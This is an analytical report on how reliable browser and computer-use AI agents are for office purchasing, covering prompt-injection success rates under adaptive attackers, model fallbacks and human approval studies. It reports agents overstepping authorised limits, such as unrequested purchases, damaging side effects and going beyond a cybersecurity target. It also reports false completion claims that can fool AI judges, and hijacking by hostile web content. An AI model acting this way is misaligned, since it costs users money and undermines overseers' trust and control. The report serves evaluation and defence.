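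Most benchmark scores can't show where in that range an agent falls. Nearly all the results on Yutori's OSWorld-Verified page come from a single run. The page gives Fable 5 a standard deviation of 0.0 because there were no repeat runs to compare, so the figure isn't evidence of consistency. Repeating the benchmark helps only if someone also compares the results task by task, because an agent could score 80% twice while failing different tasks each time. Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web Leaderboard* has stopped adding new models while its team works on measuring reliability.

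Some testing methods make agents look more dependable than they are. Huang and colleagues excluded runs that timed out or crashed and repeated them until one finished. This is reasonable for comparing the quality of finished work, but for a user each crash would be a failure. Counting the best of several attempts is even more lenient, and it roughly doubled the score of the fixed-plan agent that Foerster and colleagues tested.

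### Wrong details, false reports and blocked sites

An agent may choose the wrong item or enter the wrong information in a form. ClawBench fails a run if an important field is wrong or missing, even if the website would have accepted the form. Such errors are easy to miss because the result looks finished. Huang and colleagues point out that a written comparison can also look complete while leaving out an option the user asked for.

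A correct answer can also become wrong before anyone uses it. Huang and colleagues saved a set of agents' answers and later rechecked them against the same live pages. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30, as details such as prices and availability changed. A clerk ordering chairs from last month's comparison sheet should recheck the prices.

False reports of completion are more serious, because the user may stop looking for a problem. OSU NLP tells testers to remove an agent's final message before an AI judge reviews the run, since invented claims in the message may lead the judge to pass a failed task. The agent's summary can mislead the clerk in the same way, but the clerk can avoid this by looking for the supplier's confirmation. OpenAI reports some progress on a related fault, misleading claims about what the model can do. On its test for such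 claims, GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%, where lower is better.

Blocked websites were a frequent cause of failure on ClawBench, even though Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks that required a code sent by phone or a government ID. Agents type and move the mouse in ways that websites can recognise as automated. A block is the least harmful of these errors if the agent reports it, because the clerk can take over. It is more harmful if the agent claims success or tries to get around the block.

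These examples come from tests, so they show that the errors occur but not how often they affect consumers or offices. Actions beyond the user's request are better documented in real work. The 52 unauthorised actions that Anthropic collected from Claude Code, a programming tool, came from real use.

### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can cause damage while completing a task. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, took OSWorld tasks that an agent could already do and added something nearby that it might harm, such as another file or a protected setting. The instructions were harmless, there was no attacker, and every task could be completed safely. The agent completed all 45 tasks, which an ordinary benchmark would have scored as perfect, but in 17 of them (37.8%) it broke a safety condition, for example by overwriting unrelated content or giving too many people access.

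The researchers then had another model check each action before the agent took it. The best checker reduced unsafe completions only to 33.3% and did not increase the number of safe ones. The tasks were designed to offer tempting shortcuts, so 37.8% is not an estimate for everyday use. It does show that a task can count as a success despite side effects that a clerk would care about, such as deleting one supplier's quote while adding another's to a shared spreadsheet.

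OpenAI has published a similar comparison of several models, using computer tasks that it selected because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% |

OpenAI designed and ran this test, and its newest model did best, so outside confirmation would be valuable. The comparison also left out safeguards that the products have. With OpenAI's automatic review of actions, Sol's rate fell to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%.

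Models are more likely to exceed their authority when they can't finish a task within it. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a cybersecurity test with difficult or impossible tasks. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report published with the model, reports actions that users had not requested, "though absolute rates remain low". This is compatible with the test result because most ordinary tasks don't put the model under the same pressure.

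An agent can meet a similar obstacle in office work. If a supplier's website rejects a clerk's login, the agent might try a colleague's saved password. Keeping other people's passwords out of the agent's browser prevents this.

### Which low-stakes tasks are also reliable

The six office tasks from the five tests for low stakes look different once reliability is included.

| Task | Closest evidence | Assessment |
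|---|---|---|
| Public research | Above 90% on Online-Mind2Web, about half on full EverydayBench assignments | Reliable for simple lookups, but longer reports need checking |
| Price comparison | Comparisons form part of EverydayBench | Useful with checking, not reliable enough without it |
| Form drafting, without submitting | Every agent in FP-Agent completed short forms on test pages | Promising for short forms on sites that admit agents |
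| Collecting invoices | No close match among these benchmarks | Needs a test on the supplier's own site |
| Inbox triage | No close match, but OSGuard found damaging side effects in routine computer tasks | Neither low-stakes nor shown to be reliable |
| Placing an order | 33.3% at best on ClawBench's mix of write tasks, with older models | Not shown to be reliable |

Simple public lookups are therefore the only task here with good evidence for both low stakes and high reliability. Price comparison is still a sensible pilot because a failure can cost little. Suppose the clerk's agent failed in about 45% of runs, as the best models did on EverydayBench. The agent would still save money, given the earlier saving of $11.33 per run after checking, if the average failure cost less than about $25. Redoing the comparison by hand costs less than that, at $13.33 of the clerk's time. The calculation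 holds only if a three-minute check catches nearly every failure, and the check could easily miss an omitted supplier.

Benchmarks leave out several conditions that matter to such an office. EverydayBench ran its agents from a command line, and ClawBench connected every model to the same independent software, so neither measured auto browse in Chrome or the ChatGPT extension as customers use them. ClawBench also excluded tasks with several irreversible steps, and real payments that could not be safely intercepted. Few tests include an employer's own purchasing rules, or a request as vague as "sort out the chair order". Completing a purchase also doesn't show that the agent picked a good supplier.

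A pass rate also doesn't distinguish cheap failures from expensive ones. A mistaken order for 400 chairs and a comparison with one unsupported delivery date can each count as one failed task, so two agents with the same score could cost an office very different amounts.

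## How often malicious web content takes control of an agent

Benchmarks such as EverydayBench test agents on ordinary websites, but results on a hostile page also depend on the attacker. In Anthropic's September 2026 browser tests, prompt injections took control of Claude Fable 5.1 in 2.64% of attempts without the company's safeguards, and in none with its strongest safeguards. In a programming test from the same month, an automated attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Claude Opus 5, also without safeguards against prompt injection. Much of the difference comes from how Anthropic and its partners designed the tests.

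### Attempts and scenarios

In July 2026, Anthropic published a browser test in its system card for Opus 5. The test used 129 web environments containing attacks by professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic kept the environments out of its training data and chose ones in which the agent always saw the attack. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment, and software checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted.

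The models ran in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product that can control a browser. Anthropic first switched off its safeguards, which customers can't do, and then used auto mode, which combines its probes and its action classifier. These are the results with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts:

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
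|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% (one attempt) |

The success rate of attacks differs greatly depending on whether it is counted per attempt or per scenario. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts, but they got through at least once in 63% of scenarios. The per-attempt rate is closer to the risk from a single hostile page, while the per-scenario rate is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying, for example by sending the clerk a new email every day.

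Successes were also concentrated in a few scenarios. If each attempt against Opus 5 had independently had a 3.70% chance of success, ten attempts per scenario should have produced at least one success in about 40 scenarios. Attackers succeeded in only 11. Because Opus 5 failed repeatedly in a few scenarios, an attacker who finds one of its weaknesses can probably use it again.

A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to hijack. Mythos 5 is stronger than Sonnet 5 at most work but did far worse in this test. More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Without extended thinking, the hijacking rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 17.8%, while Opus 5's rose slightly, to 4.30%.

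### Why the figures don't form a trend

When Anthropic previewed its Chrome extension in 2025, it reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 2.64% from September 2026, because Anthropic changed the test several times in between.

| Results published | Test | What the percentage counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
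|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | An automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Attacks the agent encountered | Opus 4.5: 8.0% | 1.4% |
| April 2026 | 148 environments | Environments with a success | Opus 4.6: 80.41%; Mythos Preview: 0.68% | Mythos Preview: 0% |
| July 2026 | 129 environments, ten attempts each | Attempts | Opus 4.8: 31.5%; Opus 5: 3.70% | 0.08%; 0% |
| September 2026 | 110 environments, ten attempts each | Attempts | Opus 5: 2.09%; Fable 5.1: 2.64% | 0%; 0% |

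The November figures come from Anthropic's announcement of improved defences for the extension, and the April figures come from *Section 8*, an online summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The switch from counting attacks to counting environments could explain much of the tenfold rise between November and April, since one success in many attempts is enough for an environment to count. The table is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's agents became ten times easier to hijack over those months and then far safer by July.

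The results for the Mythos models have the same problem. Attackers succeeded against Mythos Preview in one of 148 environments in April and against its successor, Mythos 5, in 71 of 129 in July. The later model may have been worse at resisting attacks, the July attacks may have been better, or both. The published figures are not enough to tell which, because the two models were given different tests.

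Even a single model's rate can change between tests. Opus 5's rate fell from 3.70% in July to 2.09% in September, after Anthropic reduced the number of environments and changed how it ran the test. Models can be compared fairly only within the same test. In the July test, Opus 5's rate was almost nine-tenths lower than Opus 4.8's, which is real progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes.

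### When a different model answers

In September, Anthropic's browser test included fallbacks for the first time, which also affect customers. In a fallback, Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity and biology content can pass a request from a newer model to an older one, which then answers instead. With safeguards against prompt injection off, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 29 of 1,100 attempts, and Opus 4.8 was answering in 20 of those 29 cases.

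About 11% of attempts, or roughly 120, fell back to Opus 4.8. Attackers therefore succeeded in about one in six of these, compared with fewer than one in 100 of the attempts that Fable 5.1 handled alone. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the hostile text may have triggered some of the fallbacks. That would also be a concern, since an attacker might benefit from getting a weaker model to answer.

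With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1. One succeeded against the older Fable 5, after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked all the successful attacks by hand and classed the scenarios as low-severity.

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but has stricter safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. An office that buys it should ask which model takes over when those safeguards intervene, and whether Anthropic's test results include that model.

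### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist over time because developers train new models against attacks like those they have already seen. A real attacker can adapt to the new model by dropping the attacks that fail and developing the ones that nearly work, and needs to find only one remaining weakness.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, has built an automated attacker called Shade, which searches for attacks, improves them with reinforcement learning and draws on ideas from human testers. For Anthropic's programming tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer ones. In September, Gray Swan added a stronger version trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

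| Model, with extended thinking | Older attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |

All percentages are shares of attempts. The success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when the attacker improved, although the model and the 40 scenarios stayed the same. This is the clearest evidence that a low score can reflect a weak attacker. The probes blocked most of these attacks, but with 200 attempts the attacker got through at least once in all 40 scenarios. Fallbacks again affected the results, since an older model was answering during all the successes recorded for Fable 5.1 without probes.

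An earlier result for Opus 4.6, as reassuring as the browser test's, did not hold when the model was tested in a different setting. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, attacks on the model in a constrained programming environment failed every time in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

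Anthropic calls its test with the stronger Shade attacker a stress test rather than a forecast. The attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a criminal usually doesn't know what task the agent is doing or how it is set up. Repeated attempts also make detection more likely. But an attacker can subscribe to a commercial browser agent, practise on it in private, and use only the finished attack on a victim. The real risk probably lies between the results of a test with old attacks and those of a test in which the attacker has seen every scenario. That range is too wide for calculating expected losses.

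The programming tests also left out auto mode's action classifier, so they don't show that the stronger attacker would defeat all of Anthropic's safeguards. The September browser test, by contrast, may understate the risk, because Anthropic tested newer models with attacks that red-teamers had developed against Opus 4.7. Those attacks still worked on the newer models without safeguards, so they weren't trivial. But the zero for Fable 5.1 doesn't show what an attacker could achieve after practising against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on.

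### What zero successes can show

In the July result, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode in 129 scenarios, but attacks on the model alone succeeded in 11 scenarios. The Decoder's headline on the result suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, which credits the model with a result that depended on auto mode. Finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios also does not rule out a success rate high enough to matter to an office.

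Let *p* be the true chance that an attack scenario defeats the protected agent. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in all 129 is (1 − *p*)¹²⁹. The largest *p* that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

At 95% confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2.3%, though this doesn't mean that 2.3% is likely.

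The number of scenarios is a safer basis for this calculation than all 1,290 attempts, which would reduce the upper limit to about 0.23%. Using every attempt would be valid only if ten attempts at one scenario were as informative as single attempts at ten different scenarios. Successes against the unprotected Opus 5 were concentrated in certain scenarios, which suggests that they aren't.

Both versions assume that the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, but Anthropic selected them for quality and made sure that the agent saw every one. On the real web, many attacks will be cruder or the agent will never read them, which would make the true rate lower. On the other hand, a skilled attacker will look for weaknesses outside the sample. Statistical methods can't correct for that, and neither can running ten times as many of the same attacks.

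### Comparing developers

The broadest comparison across companies is a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, meaning attacks in material the agent reads while working. Gray Swan built it with several AI companies and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It began with public competitions in which people tried to make leading models leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or make unintended payments. For the version Anthropic reported in July, Gray Swan kept 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models.

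The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
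| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts did against Opus 5. Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5 by this measure. Anthropic's models also did better in an older Gray Swan benchmark, though all the models tested there looked much more vulnerable. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Success rates against rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92%.

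By September, Gray Swan's newer benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate within 15 attempts, at 1.0%, while Opus 5's rate had risen to 4.8%, more than double its July result. The best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most others fell between 24% and 53%. The test had again changed between results, with new scenarios, new attacks and the inclusion of fallbacks, so Opus 5's higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the model became easier to attack.

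Anthropic's lead is large and has appeared in several versions of the benchmark, but the comparison is partly uneven. Gray Swan tested Claude models without special protection against prompt injection, while other companies' public services may have had some. Models that were targets in the competitions also tend to do worse, because people tailored attacks to them. For this reason, Anthropic warned in July that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't comparable, and by September it reported results only for models that had not been targets.

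The benchmark covers programming, calls to software tools and operating a computer through its screen, but not the browser products that an office would buy. Nearly all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 involved operating a screen. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time in those tasks, compared with 0.3% in programming and none with software tools. A browser agent's work is closer to operating a screen than to the other two, so an overall average may make the agent look safer than it is.

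Less evidence has been published about the products themselves. VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only developer that publishes prompt injection numbers broken down by type of environment, number of attempts and safeguards. OpenAI gave no success rates for its training of the Atlas agent. SOPBench tested Atlas and Comet directly, but only for data carried from one website to another. A customer can't use any of these results to rank auto browse, the ChatGPT extension and Claude in Chrome. An independent tester would have to run the same adaptive attacker against all three, with the safeguards customers get, and publish the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded.

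Anthropic's detailed reporting puts it at some disadvantage in public debate, because a company that publishes a 90.93% failure rate looks worse than one that publishes nothing. When a company publishes no figure, customers should treat the risk as unknown, not low.

### What outside researchers have found

Outside researchers choose their own targets, so they can find weaknesses that a company's test leaves out. They usually show that an attack is possible without estimating how often it would work.

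In their study of seven browsers, Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed their attack only on Atlas. Against Claude's extension, an attacker would still need a working prompt injection, and Anthropic's tests suggest that this has become much harder with its newest models. To estimate its risk, an office needs both the study's evidence about how much an attacker could gain from a successful attack and the success rates, which measure how often attacks succeed.

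Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams successfully attacked AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. One attack targeted Claude's Chrome extension, and another corrupted an agent's memory, the information it keeps for later use. Constantin attributes all four to the same flaw.

The successful attack on Claude's extension is compatible with Anthropic's result of zero successful attacks in the same month, because that result applies only to particular models, a particular set of safeguards and 129 prepared scenarios. An outsider can try a different route, an older model or a weaker setting. One published attack is also specific to its conditions, so it can't show that an agent is easy to hijack in general. But it does show that the company's scenarios didn't cover everything, which is a good reason to give outside testers access before a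 product's release as well as after.

### From success rates to victims

An attack success rate applies only to runs in which the agent encounters an attack. The number of successful attacks an office should expect is its total number of runs, multiplied by the share that include an attack and by the success rate. The tests measure only the success rate.

Suppose each attack has a 0.2% chance of success, which was Opus 5's rate for a single attempt on Gray Swan's July benchmark. If an organisation's agents meet 500 attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is

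1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This assumes that the attacks are independent, that each has the same chance of succeeding, and that neither the agent nor the attackers improve. It also counts the attacks the agent reads, and their number is very different from the number of tasks it does.

Larger organisations will encounter 500 attacks sooner. If, as in the earlier cost example, one run in 1,000 encounters an attack, a clerk who uses an agent 20 times a day would encounter about five a year. Reaching 500 would take a century, and the chance of a successful attack would be about 1% each year. An employer with 1,000 such clerks would reach 500 in 25 working days. The same agent could be a reasonable risk for a small office and a near-certain source of incidents for a large one. But the rate of one in 1,000 is a guess, and reliable figures would be at least as useful as another benchmark.

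Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the measured attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate within 15 would have been about 38%. Attacks kept failing in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. The chance of at least one success in 500 attacks may therefore be well below 63%.

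But when successes cluster, each incident can be larger. Anthropic gives the example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarises it. Suppose 0.2% of hostile emails always work and the rest never do. If an employer receives 500 copies of one email, there is only a 0.2% chance that it works, but if it does, all 500 agents obey it. The expected number of hijacked agents is one, the same as if each copy had an independent 0.2% chance of working. An employer that could survive one leak but not 500 at once should worry more about the clustered case, even though an incident is much less likely in any given month.

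Reports of real victims would help to test these estimates. The attacks by Trail of Bits, Zenity Labs, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner were demonstrations by researchers, which show what is possible but don't count as harm to the public. The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of attacks, because a criminal has no reason to announce a success and a victim may never notice one, as Zenity's silent attack on Comet showed. A hijacked agent works in the user's own signed-in session, so the website's records may also look as though the user did everything.

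If hijacked agents often spent users' money or sent messages in their names, many people would notice and complain, so a shortage of complaints would be fair evidence that these attacks are still rare. It would be much weaker evidence about stolen data, because victims may not notice the theft. For example, a supplier who learns a rival's price from a clerk's agent can offer a slightly lower one. A shortage of complaints would also be a poor guide to future attacks, because agents have only recently become common in everyday browsers, and criminals have more reason to target them as more people sign in and let agents make payments.

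## Whether human approval catches bad actions

When a bad action gets past every automatic check, the last safeguard is often a person who must approve it. Chrome's stops before purchases, most low-stakes pilots and Meta's Rule of Two all depend on this approval. In recent experiments, people caught anywhere from less than a tenth to about three-quarters of harmful actions or flawed results.

### Four forms of approval

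A clerk can approve the agent's plan, approve each action, watch the agent work, or review the result afterwards. For the chair order, each of these checks catches different mistakes.

| Form | What it can catch | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | A misunderstood request, or a website the task doesn't need | Anything the agent meets later, such as a false price or hostile text |
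| Approving each action | A wrong quantity or address, if the prompt shows it | Harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps |
| Watching live | The agent opening the office's email while it should be comparing chairs | Quick changes, and details elsewhere on the page |
| Reviewing afterwards | A missing supplier or a wrong total, while the office can still cancel | Nothing in principle, but it comes too late for a message or a final payment |

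People combine these forms of oversight. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers set limits in advance, planned with their agents, monitored them live and reviewed their work later. In the manual mode of Anthropic's Chrome extension, Claude still prompts the user before sensitive steps, such as downloading a file, even after the user has approved its plan.

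Watching an agent live helps, but it is tiring and people still miss things. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested manipulative page designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent. However, they focused on the agent's chosen path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Several kept switching between the agent's written plan and the live browser, and often missed actions as a result.

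The timing of a check also matters, because an early mistake can spoil every later step. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people monitored agents and repaired their errors. Tasks took 13.54% less time with checks at chosen points during the task than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the checks during the task. In the chair example, a useful time to check would be after the agent finishes the comparison sheet and before it signs in to a supplier's account.

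### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object to some kinds of request.

Anthropic also measured carelessness more directly in an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

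Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because more than four in five testers approved the command even early on. None of their own files were at risk in the test environment, which may have made them less careful than a clerk spending the office's money. Anthropic also sells the automatic alternative to these prompts, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about agents that work with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent's actions go ahead automatically, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative.

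Attackers may learn to exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Errors that look like good work

People also miss errors when they have time to look. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a browser. In one task, users asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and guessed it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

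People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. With only 12 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a modest improvement in accuracy.

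Confidence was just as misleading in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a programming study in which 36 people received code from an agent. Some of the code contained planted defects that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

A visible failure made reviewers more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group is very small, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

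Most participants in one study failed to notice an agent's bad behaviour even when warned. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, including a travel agent that inflated a rival's price to favour a particular vendor. Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything unusual after a single disclaimer at the start, compared with 20% who saw a constant reminder and 25% who received an alert that interrupted their work. Participants were not asked to approve specific actions, so the study measures general alertness, not how well people read confirmation prompts.

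### When the prompt leaves out the problem

A careful reader can still approve a harmful action if the approval prompt leaves out the relevant fact. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hostile text leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user could discover the problem only by knowing how the agent had made the file.

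The researchers tested four prompts on 80 people, who made 960 decisions about email, documents and procurement.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
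| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the further gain from rearranging it could be due to chance. The better prompts also took about twice as long to read as the shortest one, so an office can't use them for every click. Half of the requests in the study were malicious, so the people reviewing them had far more reason to be suspicious than a clerk who sees one bad order a year.

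For the 40 chairs, the difference between a poor prompt and a good one might look like this:

| | Poor prompt | Good prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request | Missing | 40 office chairs, at most $6,500 in total, by 18 December |
| Action | Submit this form? | Place this order and pay now |
| Quantity | Missing | 40 single chairs |
| Price | $150 | $6,000 plus $380 for delivery, $6,380 in total |
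| Recipient | The website's address | The supplier's registered name and the office's delivery address |
| Best other offer | Missing | $6,240, including delivery |
| Gaps | Missing | The agent found no return terms |

Only the good prompt lets the clerk see that the agent compared prices before adding delivery charges and so picked the wrong supplier.

The figures in the approval prompt should come from ordinary software that reads the basket, since a hijacked agent could describe the order falsely. The software should also check the basket again just before payment, in case it has changed since the clerk approved it. If the basket contains 400 chairs instead of 40, the software can block the order by comparing the two numbers, so the clerk doesn't have to notice the extra zero.

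### Approving things nobody asked for

Even an accurate prompt may not stop an agent from exceeding its task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond its assigned tasks.

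People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the seven unrequested actions. When software approved some routine actions and referred the rest, people allowed 46.1%. Another group first wrote standing rules for categories such as spending money. They mostly chose to have the agent ask each time, and then approved 66.8% of the prompts about unrequested actions. Yan recruited some of this last group separately, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random. Some participants may also have wanted extras such as the lounge pass. Still, the tendency to approve extras matters for an office with a budget.

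People are similarly generous with data. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding what it could share with various tools. Their decisions depended on the setting, the type of data and their attitude to privacy. On average, they gave standing permission for 55.6% of entertainment requests but only 22.2% of financial ones. When participants wrongly believed that a task required the data the assistant asked for, they shared it about 78% of the time.

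The researchers built a model to predict each person's standing decisions. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of decisions it was most confident about. Always predicting that the person would share would have been right about 69% of the time. The model would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused. Even a perfect model would reproduce people's habit of sharing too much, so it could save them time without making their choices safer.

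### Letting software approve routine actions

If people approve nearly everything, it may be better to ask them less often. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), over six times as many as the testers did. Its success rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

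The main objection to automated approval is that nobody sees the actions the software wrongly approves. In Anthropic's figures, the classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both would have caught 943 commands instead of 937, which suggests that the inattentive reviewers in this experiment added almost nothing.

A reviewer who sees a few well-designed prompts could add much more, for example by catching actions that the classifier wrongly treats as authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to important systems. The chair order is a good candidate for human review because it is rare and expensive, and the clerk has information that the software lacks, such as whether the office needs armrests.

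Current products may not let users divide the work this way. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers they could neither understand nor control.

An office can find more of the harmful actions its software misses by having someone inspect a sample of the actions the software approved. But if one approved action in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no harmful actions. It is better to inspect every approved action that sent a message or changed an account, and to sample the rest.

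### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An office can test whether approval works by planting faulty proposals and counting how many its reviewers catch. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this method, using proposals that are seriously wrong but that the system blocks even if a reviewer approves them. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If a prompt takes 30 seconds to read and a clerk usually approves it in three, the clerk isn't reading all of it, and the agent is acting more independently than the office's policy allows.

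For purchases, the planted errors could include a wrong quantity, a changed delivery address, an unrequested extra and a supplier with a name similar to the correct one. The office should report each type separately, because a clerk may catch every wrong quantity but miss every false supplier. It should also count how many correct orders the clerk rejects, since a clerk who rejected every order would catch every error.

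How many errors a reviewer has to catch depends on how often the agent makes them. If a share *p* of its proposed orders are bad and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those, the share of bad orders that go through is

*p* × (1 − *c*)

In the earlier example, ordering with an agent saved money only if a $6,000 mistake happened less than once in about 530 orders. If 2% of proposed orders contained such a mistake, the clerk would have to catch about 91% of the mistakes. With the best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, people rejected about 76% of unsafe requests. A clerk might do better with obvious errors such as a wrong total, but the office would have to measure that.

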